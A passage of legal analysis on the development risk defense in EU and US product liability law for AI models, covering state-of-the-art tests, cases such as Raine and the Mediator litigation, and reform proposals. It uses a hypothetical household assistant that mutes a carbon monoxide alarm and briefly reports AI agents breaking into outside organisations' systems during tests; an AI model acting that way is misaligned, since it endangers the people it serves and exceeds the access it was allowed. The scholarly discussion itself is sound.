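The finished version, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), adopted the majority position. Section 2 keeps full strict liability for manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, it limits liability to foreseeable risks. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided those risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The same test applies to warnings, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

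The tenant's alternative design would be the fixed rule that keeps the alarm on. According to the official comments, courts have used "state of the art" in several senses. For design claims, the test in the comments is feasibility, meaning whether the manufacturer could practically have adopted the alternative when it sold the product. The plaintiff will find this harder to prove if the product was already the safest in use, but she can still try.

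She would also have to show that the risk was foreseeable. This is seldom disputed for ordinary machines, because experts can generally tell how a machine might hurt someone. It is disputed more often for drugs and toxic chemicals, and the comments rule out liability for risks that were unforeseeable at the time of sale. They require the plaintiff to show that the "relevant manufacturing community" knew or should have known of the risk. For a frontier model, that community might be a handful of companies. The EU test counts accessible knowledge from any industry and requires the defendant to prove that it was not enough to reveal the defect.

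Under the comments, a seller must carry out reasonable testing before marketing a product and is treated as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed, so a company cannot benefit from failing to look. This rule of constructive knowledge resolves the circularity problem in principle, but the tenant would have to prove what testing was reasonable and what it would have shown, on a model she cannot examine. If long-memory tests were new and expensive, the company would also argue that skipping them was reasonable.

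Few courts follow the Restatement in full. According to Sharkey, the requirement of a reasonable alternative design has not spread widely. She also points to section 10, under which a seller that learns of a substantial risk after the sale, or reasonably should have learned of it, may have to warn people. This is the closest American counterpart to the EU's moving date, but it is weaker because the later discovery does not make a design defective if it was acceptable at the time of sale.

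### Statutes that make it a defense or a presumption

Some legislatures have restored part of the protection for manufacturers that the strictest courts removed. The Missouri Supreme Court held in 1984 that makers of asbestos products could be liable for unknowable dangers, and the legislature reversed that rule three years later. Montana's legislature limited *Sternhagen* in 2023. Colorado uses a rebuttable presumption of no defect, so the injured person can still try to prove one.

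| State | What helps the manufacturer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Nobody knew of the danger or could reasonably have discovered it when the product reached the market | Complete defense to a strict liability claim for failure to warn, which the defendant must prove |
| Colorado | The product matched the state of the art at the time of sale, "as distinguished from industry standards" | The law presumes that the product was not defective, and the plaintiff may rebut this |
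| Montana | No reasonable alternative available at the first sale would have made the design, testing or labeling safer | A defense to any product liability claim |

Missouri's statute is about knowability and comes closest to the European clause, although "reasonably" makes it easier to satisfy. Colorado's explicitly sets custom aside.

Montana's statute is harder to classify. Its text, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Liability of seller of product for physical harm to user or consumer* (2025), concerns alternatives and does not mention knowledge of the danger. As worded, the household company would lose if the fixed alarm rule was a reasonable alternative available at the first sale, even if nobody could have foreseen the need for it. *Sternhagen* would survive to that extent. But the section also covers methods of "testing", so if no block on muting alarms had been available, the company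 could argue that no better test was available either. Boranian (2023), writing for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, presumed that the defendant would have to prove that no alternative existed, but would have preferred to make the plaintiff prove that one did.

The Montana Code Annotated also contains a presumption that a product was not defective if it met mandatory government safety standards addressing the risk that caused the harm. This presumption would help an AI developer little as long as the United States has few binding technical standards for models.

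Under all three statutes, the relevant time is when the product was sold or first reached the market. That rule suits a tractor better than an AI model that its developer updates every month. A court would have to decide whether each update counts as a new product with a new date. The EU directive at least addresses this question in its text.

### Chatbots in American courts

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American judges have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is one. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such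 as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's messages. EU law treats software as a product but not information, which leaves a similar line to draw.

That order decided only that the case could continue, so it did not address what the company could have known. In January 2026, before any jury had considered that question, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

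*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the state-of-the-art question in California. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed the suit in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design and failure to warn. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability and places *Raine* in the first major batch of such suits. The batch also includes *Montoya*, against Character Technologies in Colorado, and *Shamblin*, against OpenAI in California.

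In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed, among other things, misuse and "unforeseeable use". That argument concerns what the user did. It is not clear that any AI developer has yet argued that nobody could have discovered a danger in the model itself. Under *Anderson*, the parents would have to prove on their warning claim that the risk was knowable. On the design claim, California law lets them either rely on what ordinary consumers expect or make the company justify the design by weighing its benefits against its risks. A developer that pleaded unknowability would also give the other side a reason to request its internal test results.

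Other courts need not follow the Florida order, and judges disagree about digital products in general. Mindy Duffourc found that the same online gambling application was a product in one state but not in another, according to the article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Pending bills would settle by statute whether AI is a product.

A court that accepts a model as a product still has to choose the type of defect, and that choice could make knowability irrelevant. Under the Third Restatement, a manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, and the maker is liable however careful it was. In an abstract published by The ALI Adviser in 2026, Mark Geistfeld, who is drafting the American Law Institute's principles on civil liability for AI, warns that developers typically state safety measures as goals, such as filtering out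 harmful content. Every harm that gets through then departs from what the developer intended. The tenant could make the same argument about her alarm if the company had instructed the model to keep residents safe.

Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a company that added a safeguard would be strictly liable each time the safeguard failed. He would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning of the inherent dangers. That test would remove the tax, but knowability would matter again because the test assumes an adequate warning, and a company can only warn about dangers that somebody can discover.

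## Three views on what should happen to the defense

Lawyers and politicians disagree about how to treat the development risk defense when the product is an AI model. Some would deny it to AI developers, some would leave it unchanged, and others would keep it but change what a developer has to prove. Each position is partly an answer to the circularity problem, which combines three problems that need different remedies.

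### The three forms of circularity

In steps, the circularity argument runs like this:

1. A developer escapes liability if the knowledge accessible at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect.
2. Much of what anyone could learn about a frontier model comes from experiments that need the developer's access to the model, its training records or its usage logs.
3. The developer decides which experiments to run, what to write down and what to publish.
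4. The developer therefore helps to set the standard by which a court will judge it, and may do better in court if it has learned less.

The argument is weak where outsiders can run the experiments themselves. Anyone with an account can find out that a chatbot gives bad advice about medicines. A fault that appears only after the chatbot has stored months of memory is much harder for outsiders to find. The developer can influence the outcome for such a fault in three ways.

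A developer can hold the evidence of what was known. Suppose an engineer at the household company simulated six months of memory before launch, saw the model mute the alarm in 3 runs out of 400, and mentioned this in an internal chat. The engineer knew of the danger, but the tenant has no way to learn of the message. An objective test alone would not bring the message into court. It may even help the company, which can argue that a result seen by five employees was not accessible to anyone else. Only rules about disclosure, or about who loses when records are missing, can remedy this circularity of evidence.

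The developer can also choose what to research. Suppose nobody ran the simulation. If researchers already knew how to run one, the company gains nothing under the objective test by having skipped it. But perhaps nobody had worked out how to simulate long memories, because the few companies with a reason to do so spent their money on other things. The objective test then gives the wrong answer, or at least an uncomfortable one, since it relies on the existing state of knowledge regardless of why that knowledge is so poor. The New Jersey judges in *Beshada* noticed the same gap in asbestos research, and frontier AI has fewer outsiders who could fill it. Ramakrishnan cites a Stanford University index showing that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025. The figure doesn't measure who studies the models, but some kinds of study are possible only for someone who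 has the model.

Finally, most of the people qualified to testify have ties to the defendant or its rivals. Even if the tenant's lawyer obtains every file, someone has to explain to the judge what the files mean and whether a competent tester would have found the fault. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier developers founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organizations, and he thinks many of these people probably still hold shares or options in their old firms. The organizations also rely on the developers to give them access to the models voluntarily, so they have a strong reason not to upset the developers. His example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, several of whose employees used to work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. To show that professors face a different kind of pressure, he quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind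 Narayanan, who wrote that his field is "captured by the industry" because research succeeds only if the wider research community accepts it.

None of this shows that such experts would testify dishonestly, and people who leave a company are sometimes its harshest critics. But an objective test does not reduce circularity of expertise and may increase it. Under that test, the court considers what the *most advanced* knowledge could reveal, so it relies on the small group of specialists with the closest ties to the industry. This hurts the tenant less in Europe, where the company needs a persuasive expert to establish its defense, than in California, where she needs one herself if her claim is about a missing warning.

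### Removing the defense for AI

Supporters of removal argue that a company chooses to take a risk when it sells a product it cannot predict. Borghetti (2023), in *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, writes that when unpredictability is part of a product's nature, harm from it is a "typical risk of the product", which the manufacturer should bear. For example, a fireworks company knows that some rockets veer into the crowd, even though it cannot know which ones will. Similarly, the household company knew that it could not fully foresee its model's behavior, even if it did not know that the model would mute an alarm.

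Borghetti had earlier served on the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts that the European Commission set up in 2018. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), recommended that producers of new digital technology be liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as they still control the updates. The group added without qualification that "a development risk defence should not apply", but its explanation is narrower and would deny the defense where "it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur".

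Under the flat version of the rule, the household company loses the defense because it controls the updates. Under the narrower version, a court must also ask whether the company could have predicted that something unexpected would happen. A frontier developer nearly always could have, so the difference hardly matters for frontier models, though it might for the software in a simple thermostat. The group gave the familiar reasons of spreading the cost over all buyers and encouraging prevention, and thought they applied equally well to digital products.

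Izquierdo Grau reaches a similar conclusion using the example of self-driving cars. These cars decide using data that they and the rest of their fleet have collected, so he considers their decisions more predictable than people assume, even when they are unreasonable. He regards any remaining unpredictability as an implicit risk of all products with AI in them, so he thinks it cannot count as an unknown risk. He also thinks a manufacturer has little excuse if it can update its product and consult a European database of software vulnerabilities. He would abolish the defense for AI or interpret it very restrictively, and keep it for medicines and food. Spain, where he teaches, does nearly the opposite, denying the defense for medicines and food but allowing it for other products.

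His argument from fleet data doesn't apply well to frontier models, because a general-purpose model, unlike a self-driving car, may be used in situations unlike anything in its records. The argument from implicit risk is better because it works even if nobody could have predicted the particular behavior.

Borghetti would abolish the defense for every product. He found only one judgment, from 2021, in which France's highest civil court had let a defendant escape liability through it. That case concerned a manufacturing defect, and it is disputed whether the defense is available for such defects at all. A few French appeal courts had accepted it for a single drug, mostly because the claimants had failed to contest the point. He knew of no EU country with a significant number of successes. Yet French defendants often plead it, which prolongs lawsuits, and they can use the threat of it to discourage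 victims from suing. He concludes that the defense has considerable drawbacks and protects manufacturers very little.

Two of his arguments are in tension when applied to AI. He argues that removing the defense would barely affect insurance premiums because undiscoverable defects are so rare, but also that self-learning products may behave in ways that were "totally unpredictable" at the time of sale. If he is right about AI, undiscoverable defects may stop being rare, and past litigation is a poor guide to what removal would cost. In that case, removal would also help injured people much more than the French cases suggest.

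Izquierdo Grau reports, citing the memorandum that accompanied the Commission's 2022 proposal, that most consumer and business organizations opposed removing the defense. That description combines two groups with opposite interests, so it does not show how the consumer organizations alone divided. The consumer's argument for removal is still Lord Allen's point about guinea pigs.

Another proposal would largely bypass the defense. Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, advocates strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. According to the CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, he found even the updated product liability directive inadequate for systems this complex, opaque and autonomous. If an injured person had to prove only that a high-risk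 system caused the harm, and not that it was defective, the defense would rarely matter. The tenant might not benefit, though, because a household assistant may not count as high-risk. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also thought smart home appliances were usually poor candidates for strict liability for their operators.

### Keeping the defense, or the negligence standard

Keeping the law as it is would preserve the defense in Europe and rules close to negligence in much of the United States. People justify both with arguments about fairness, insurance and innovation, but these arguments do not support both equally well.

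The Commission explained its position only briefly in 2022. Izquierdo Grau recounts that a recital to its proposal said manufacturers should have the defense "in the interests of a fair apportionment of risks", and that most respondents to its public consultation had opposed deleting it. He finds their opposition understandable because the directive covers ordinary physical goods and electricity as well as software. For the same reason, the consultation is weak evidence of what people thought about AI in particular.

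The fairness argument for the defense is that a company cannot guard against a danger that nobody can find, so making it pay penalizes it for bad luck. But the accident was bad luck for the tenant too, and she had no share of the profits. Ramakrishnan, the leading recent defender of negligence for frontier AI, mostly sets aside fairness between the two parties. He writes that tort law and ordinary morality are both deeply divided about when fairness favors liability without fault. He relies instead on how each rule affects accidents and the benefits people get from AI.

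Some scholars argue that nobody can insure an unknown risk because nobody can predict it. Borghetti calls this a play on words, since insurers don't foresee the particular design defects they end up paying for. If they did, they would have refused the coverage. Ramakrishnan's worry is more specific to AI. People can use or modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer has far more trouble foreseeing misuse, and insuring against it, than the developer of a single-purpose model. He cites a 2012 California decision, *O'Neil v. Crane Co.*, which doubted that the maker of a sound component could insure against every hazard in every product that might contain it.

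His argument about innovation concerns benefits that go to people other than the developer. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Or a university might carelessly retrain a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnose a patient. If the developer had to pay in every such case, it might withhold capabilities that do far more good than harm, because it would bear all the losses and receive only part of the benefit.

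These examples make a good case against holding developers liable for everything their models help to cause, but they are much less relevant to the development risk defense. A model that teaches programming well isn't defective, so its developer would owe nothing for the theft under product liability law even without the defense.

Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy is likewise an argument for negligence only. Take a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. A precaution costing $10 million would reduce the damage to $50 billion without making the disaster less likely. Under strict liability the company would lose its $5 billion either way, so its expected loss is

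0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

with or without the precaution, and the $10 million buys it nothing. Under negligence, the precaution might count as reasonable care, and then the company would owe nothing. It would spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, the strength of this incentive depends on how well courts recognize which precautions really reduce the risk. The European defense does not reward precautions in this way. A careful developer and a careless one have the same defense if nobody could have discovered the defect, and neither has it if somebody could.

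Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, argues that some failures come from emergent behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. No reasonable precaution would have stopped them, so in his view a negligence claim would fail. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, however carefully it sells it. He thinks a jury would react badly to a developer that released a dangerous model and then said it had no way to reduce the danger, and that this argument would invite punitive damages, which courts add to punish outrageous conduct. He looked for cases in which an AI developer facing a claim over dangerously misaligned behavior had said the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers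 had all said that they took reasonable precautions.

On unpredictability, the main defender of negligence is quite close to those who would abolish the European defense. Both hold that a developer should not escape liability merely because its model did something nobody expected. But under negligence the tenant must persuade a jury that the remaining risk was too large to justify the release, which she would not have to do if Europe abolished the defense.

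Ramakrishnan defends negligence, but with large qualifications. He would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if the model had plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He also accepts that any liability rule gives developers some reason not to investigate their own products, and concludes that regulators or independent experts must oversee safety testing before harm occurs.

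### Keeping the defense but changing the proof

A third, loose group takes a position between these camps and would keep the defense for dangers that nobody could discover but make it harder to claim. Some of them have written about the defense only in passing or have focused on safety records.

The mildest proposal would change only how courts interpret the defense, by having them take account of how much easier it has become to reach the most advanced knowledge. A company in 1985 might have had an excuse for missing a Japanese journal article, but a company with modern search and translation tools does not. Izquierdo Grau attributes this proposal to the legal scholar Miquel Martín-Casals and to the European Law Institute's response to a Commission consultation, *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, by Koch, Borghetti and colleagues. Borghetti signed this response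 before he published his argument for abolishing the defense. The change would help a claimant when the relevant knowledge was public but obscure, though it would not help the tenant obtain an internal chat message.

Others focus on what developers have to record. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier developers disclose so little about their testing that outsiders struggle to verify their safety claims or to establish liability after an accident. It cites research finding that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. This is close to circularity of research, since officials and companies could follow every formal procedure and still avoid learning what they did not want to know.

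Their remedy is detailed documentation based on outside standards. They want the next version of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, to require developers to record their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them. They cite the case of the tugs without radios to argue that even a voluntary standard can have legal force in American courts. If the household company had followed such a rule, it would have had to record why it did not test months of stored memory. The tenant's lawyer could then have started from that explanation instead of guessing which tests the company had considered.

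Changing the rules of proof has advantages over removing the defense. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, which gives it a selfish reason to keep records. Removing the defense would weaken that reason, because the developer would pay for an undiscoverable defect however good its records were. Changing the rules of proof also keeps an excuse for the rare danger that no amount of honest work would have revealed. In the EU it may be easier to achieve, since a state that wants to remove the defense for AI has to satisfy the conditions of Article 18.

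Ramakrishnan lists several laws with similar aims that a legislature could pass. A developer that had wrongfully injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer had used. These measures would make it more expensive not to look for dangers, but they apply only once a court has found the developer liable, so they would not themselves prove that a danger was knowable. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough.

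Lawmakers could both abolish the defense and make claims easier to prove. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended doing both, and proposed that courts presume the missing facts against a company that failed to keep logs.

Borghetti's complaint about cost is a serious objection to this approach. Every new rule about records and presumptions gives the parties something else to dispute, whereas abolition would avoid the argument about what was knowable. Better records also leave the hardest part of circularity of research unsolved, because if nobody had invented the relevant test, a judge cannot learn what it would have shown from a complete file of the tests the company ran.

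### The withdrawn directive and the debate of October 2026

European lawmakers have been arguing about AI liability since at least 2020, when Parliament proposed a regulation with strict liability for high-risk AI and fault-based liability for the rest. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed two directives. One became the product liability directive of 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

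The withdrawal did not affect the development risk defense, which is part of the product liability directive. The withdrawn directive would also have helped few of the claimants defeated by that defense, because a company that could not have discovered a danger was probably not at fault for missing it. It would mainly have benefited people whose losses product liability does not cover. They now depend on national fault rules, without the help with proof that the Commission had proposed.

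Interest revived in 2026 after AI agents got into outside organizations' systems during tests. At a summit in Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, repeatedly said that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Some members of the European Parliament disagreed. In an interview published as *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among those who saw gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the center-right, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

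Stanciuc reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split when Parliament debated the subject on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She said that if a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force.

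The charger is an easy case because engineers know how to test one, and the development risk defense matters only for dangers that no such test would reveal. The 2024 directive already applies the same rules to software as to chargers. Van Sparrentak's demand about testing and development is more significant, because the directive deals with products on the market and leaves out purely professional property. If a model still under test broke into a company's systems, the directive would do little for the company. A new act could therefore fill this gap without changing the defense.

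A 2025 California law, included in Ramakrishnan's survey of recent legislation, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously as a defense to civil liability. A developer there could still try to argue that nobody could have discovered what the model would do.

### Where the views divide

The choice between these positions depends on three disputed questions. One is whether a developer's private research counts as accessible knowledge. If it does, the tenant can defeat the defense by obtaining the engineer's chat message, and better disclosure may be the only reform needed. If it does not, a company could find a defect, tell nobody and still plead that the defect was undiscoverable, which would be a strong reason to abolish the defense.

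Another question is whether unpredictable behavior is an undiscoverable defect at all. Borghetti and Izquierdo Grau treat unpredictability as a risk that the manufacturer knows about when it sells the product. A court that agreed might reject the defense under the present wording, and abolishing the defense would then change fewer results than either side expects. But the directive's test is whether the *defectiveness* could be discovered, and a manufacturer can know that a model will sometimes surprise its users without being able to discover that it will mute an alarm.

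The last question is whether the defense discourages testing. If developers test less because they are protected when they don't know about a danger, it is hard to justify leaving the defense as it is. But if they test less because any record of a danger can be used against them in court, abolishing the defense will not solve the problem, since they would still fear liability.

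## Whether a developer's unpublished research counts as knowledge

If the tenant's lawyer obtains the engineer's chat message about the 400 simulated runs, the company can still argue that it does not count as accessible knowledge, because nobody outside the company could have read it. The strength of that argument depends on what "accessible" means, which the European Court of Justice left to national courts.

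### Research published in Manchuria

The limit goes back to Advocate General Tesauro's opinion in the case about the British Act. Tesauro compared two studies that find the same danger. A researcher at an American university publishes one in English in an international journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes the other in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. Tesauro thought it unrealistic and unreasonable to suppose that a European manufacturer was as likely to hear of the Chinese study as the American one. A manufacturer should therefore not be liable merely because "the brilliant Asian researcher had discovered the defect".

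His general rule was that the state of knowledge includes everything in the "information circuit of the scientific community", subject to a reasonable view of how far the information could actually circulate. The European Court of Justice required knowledge to be accessible but did not expressly adopt his rule.

Tesauro's example concerns published work that few people could find. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a claim by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood, the English judge Mr Justice Burton raised the case of unpublished work. Both sides accepted Tesauro's account as the law, but Burton found it unclear what the "Manchuria exception" meant in practice. He told the lawyers that Manchuria would be a bad example if the product were something the region was renowned for, perhaps yoghurt. He thought it better to "regard as Manchuria perhaps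 an unpublished document or unpublished research" kept in a particular company's laboratory or research department.

That sentence is weak authority, though a developer's lawyer would quote it. Burton wrote "perhaps", and he added that the issue fortunately did not arise, because specialists had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection. His remark was therefore unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. Burton also didn't say whose laboratory he had in mind. The comparison with Manchuria suits a rival's laboratory, which the defendant cannot enter, much better than the defendant's own.

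Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001), a lawyers' summary from the same year, omits these qualifications and states that research of this kind would not count as accessible.

### Four versions of the alarm case

The table applies three approaches to the muted alarm. A literal reading of the EU rule counts only knowledge that circulates among scientists, regardless of what the defendant knew. A purposive reading interprets the rule in light of its aim of dividing risk fairly between manufacturers and injured people. The last column gives the usual American approach, under which a seller is responsible for risks it knew about and risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

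| Situation at the relevant time | EU rule, literal reading | EU rule, purposive reading | US constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published work described the danger | Defense fails | Defense fails | The company should have known |
| Only the defendant knew | Defense may succeed | Defense fails | The company did know |
| Only a rival knew | Defense succeeds, unless accessible methods would have revealed the danger | Same as the literal reading | The company should have known only if its own reasonable testing would have shown the danger |
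| Nobody knew, but a feasible test would have shown it | Defense fails if accessible methods were enough for the test | Same as the literal reading | The company should have known if it was reasonable to expect the test |

Suppose a competitor had found before the launch that long memories led its own household model to mute alarms, and had told nobody. The defendant could not have read the competitor's files, so they are as inaccessible as the Manchurian journal. But the discovery is evidence that the defect could be found. The defense should fail if the competitor used published techniques, because accessible knowledge was then enough to reveal the defect, but it should hold if the competitor had invented a technique and kept it secret. The tenant may never learn which kind of technique the competitor used. The European Union's 2024 directive lets her demand evidence from the defendant,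 but she would need some other national procedure to obtain a competitor's files.

The same distinction between a finding and the method behind it helps the tenant when only the defendant knew of the defect. If the engineer ran the 400 simulations with published tools, her message proves that the defect "could be discovered", and the company loses even on the literal reading. That reading protects a company only if discovering the defect depended on something nobody else had, such as an unpublished technique for simulating memory.

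Usage logs are harder to classify. A developer might find the muted alarms by searching its logs for "monoxide", which takes no special technique, but only the developer has the logs. The developer would argue that its private observations are not scientific knowledge that anyone else could access. The tenant would argue that everyone knows how to search a log, and that the law has always assumed a tester who has access to the product and its records. No court seems to have settled this question for software.

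When nobody knew of the danger, the European and American rules differ most over the cost of discovering it. If a $50 million simulation would surely have exposed the fault, a company that did not run it would probably lose the defense in Europe, because the European clause makes no allowance for expense. An American jury could find that reasonable testing did not require the simulation. Tesauro's opinion supports the stricter European result. In a passage that Burton quoted, Tesauro wrote that a producer can guard against foreseeable risks by "stepping up experimentation and research investment", or by buying insurance.

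### The maker that secretly knew

There is a respectable literal argument that a company that hid a danger can keep the defense, though that result would be odd. Recital 52 of the 2024 directive ties the standard to accessible knowledge "and not to the actual knowledge of the economic operator in question". The European Court of Justice also wrote in 1997 that the defense does not depend on what the producer "actually or subjectively" knew. An objective test also treats every defendant the same way for the same product. If private knowledge counted, the frontier developer might lose the defense while the appliance company that licensed its model kept it.

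The history of those words supports the opposite reading. The 1997 case concerned manufacturers that knew too little. The Court's presumption that a producer is informed of the most advanced knowledge stops a company from relying on its ignorance, which a company that did know could not do anyway.

The accessibility limit doesn't help the company much either. The Court described it as a condition for using knowledge "as against the producer", so it protects a manufacturer that could not have found a remote study. The household company could have found its engineer's message in its own chat system. The wording also counts against the company, because a defect that somebody has discovered is one that could be discovered.

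Siding with the tenant is also fairer, because the developer could have postponed the launch, blocked the model from muting alarms, or warned its customers, while she could do nothing about a danger she had never heard of. Treating the two defendants differently is a minor drawback, since the tenant could still recover in full from the developer for the defective component even if the appliance company keeps its defense.

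The purposive reading is better, though it leaves unclear what it means for a company to know something. Five employees saw a result in 3 of 400 runs. Perhaps none of them told a manager, and perhaps they blamed a fault in the simulator. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and whether an odd test result amounts to knowledge of a *defect*.

### Servier and Mediator

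French courts have come closest to answering these questions, in litigation over Mediator, a drug that Les Laboratoires Servier sold in France from 1976 to 2009. The body converts part of the drug's active ingredient, benfluorex, into norfenfluramine, which it also produces from the fenfluramines, a family of appetite suppressants. By 1997 scientists had linked the fenfluramines to damaged heart valves and to potentially fatal high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

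The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, first upheld Servier's civil liability in September 2017, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator la Cour de cassation valide définitivement la responsabilité civile de Servier*. Two months later, the court considered the case of a man who had taken Mediator between 2003 and 2009 and needed an artificial heart valve. Servier argued that the relevant knowledge had to concern Mediator itself, not just a related drug. It said that Mediator produced much less norfenfluramine in the blood, and that doctors had reported only two confirmed cases of valve damage before 2009.

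The court rejected the defense. It approved the appeal judges' reasoning that the known dangers of similar drugs should have led Servier to investigate, and at least to inform doctors and patients. Mediator had also left the Swiss market in 1998, and the Spanish and Italian markets by about 2003. The court judged the state of knowledge as of when the patient's batch went on sale, so Servier could not rely on how little scientists knew in 1976.

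This ruling would help the tenant if researchers had published similar failures in an earlier version of the household model, or in another company's model trained in much the same way. The developer would answer, as Servier did, that its product was different. The strength of that answer would depend on how similar the models were, and there is no equivalent of a shared metabolite to settle it. In any case, the warning signs in the 2017 case were public.

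The Cour de cassation's *Première chambre civile — 6 décembre 2023* (2023) dealt with secret knowledge in the case of a woman who took Mediator from January 2006 to October 2009 and developed heart valve disease. The Versailles appeal court had accepted Servier's defense, although in 2016 it had rejected the same defense in the case of the man with the artificial valve. It had also adopted the literal reading, writing that Servier's own knowledge of the defect made no difference.

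The Cour de cassation overturned that decision. It held that a claimant does not have to show that the producer knew of the defect to defeat the defense, but that such knowledge necessarily rules the defense out. The appeal court had also failed to answer the patient's argument about the Swiss, Spanish and Italian withdrawals. On the French view, then, a company must answer for at least what the objective test covers, and its actual knowledge can only add to that. If the engineer's message shows that the household company knew of the defect, the company cannot rely on the defense.

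The ruling is still a modest precedent. A small panel of judges issued it, the court left it out of its official Bulletin, and its reasoning on this point is one sentence long. The judges did not ask the European Court of Justice for guidance, so courts in other countries are free to disagree. They also did not decide whether Servier had in fact known, and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris.

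Two weeks later, different judges of the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) ruled in the criminal case against Servier. They found that Mediator suppressed appetite weakly but indisputably, that Servier had knowingly concealed this from the start, and that those responsible for selling the drug had hidden from doctors and patients that it was related to the fenfluramines. In their view, Servier should have warned of the lung disease from 1995 and of the valve disease from 1997. They fined six Servier companies about €9.2 million in total and ordered them to pay health insurers more than €415 million for their financial losses.

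Servier concealed what kind of drug Mediator was, and a pharmacologist who knew that could have inferred the danger. These findings fall slightly short of showing that the company knew of the defect and hid it. The judges, like the trial court before them, did not find a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty. An AI developer could be in a similar position if it knew that it had trained its model to put reducing interruptions above almost everything else, but had never asked what the model would do with an alarm.

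The case also gives an idea of the time and evidence needed to prove concealment. Patients filed their complaints in November 2010, and the appeal ruling came thirteen years later, after 99 days of hearings and testimony from 69 witnesses. A tenant with one injury and one lawyer could not bring a case of that size by herself.

### Suing for fault instead

A company that hid a danger may be liable even if the development risk defense succeeds, because the injured person can also sue it for fault. In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-21.179* (2023), another Mediator patient was too late to bring a product liability claim. The court allowed her to sue for fault instead if she could prove that Servier's own wrongdoing caused her harm. Its examples of wrongdoing were keeping a product on the market while knowing of its defect and failing to stay alert to its risks.

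It was unclear whether EU law permitted this, since claimants might use a fault claim to get around the directive's limits. On 26 March 2026, in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*, a vaccine case, the European Court of Justice held that such claims may run alongside the directive as long as they rest on something other than the defect itself (Dilworth, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, 2026). Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the judgment as endorsing the French court's reasoning. The ruling concerned the 1985 directive, but Dilworth expects the same result under the new one, whose Article 2(4)(b) also preserves claims on other grounds.

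If a court accepted the literal reading, the tenant could therefore still use the chat message to sue the household company for fault. She would have to prove fault, whereas under the directive the company has to prove its defense. Without the message, a fault claim would have little chance of success.

### How much developers know that others do not

Private knowledge matters in court only if developers have a lot of it. They know more than outsiders about how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects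 of their models after release. A low score does not show that a company has found a danger and hidden it.

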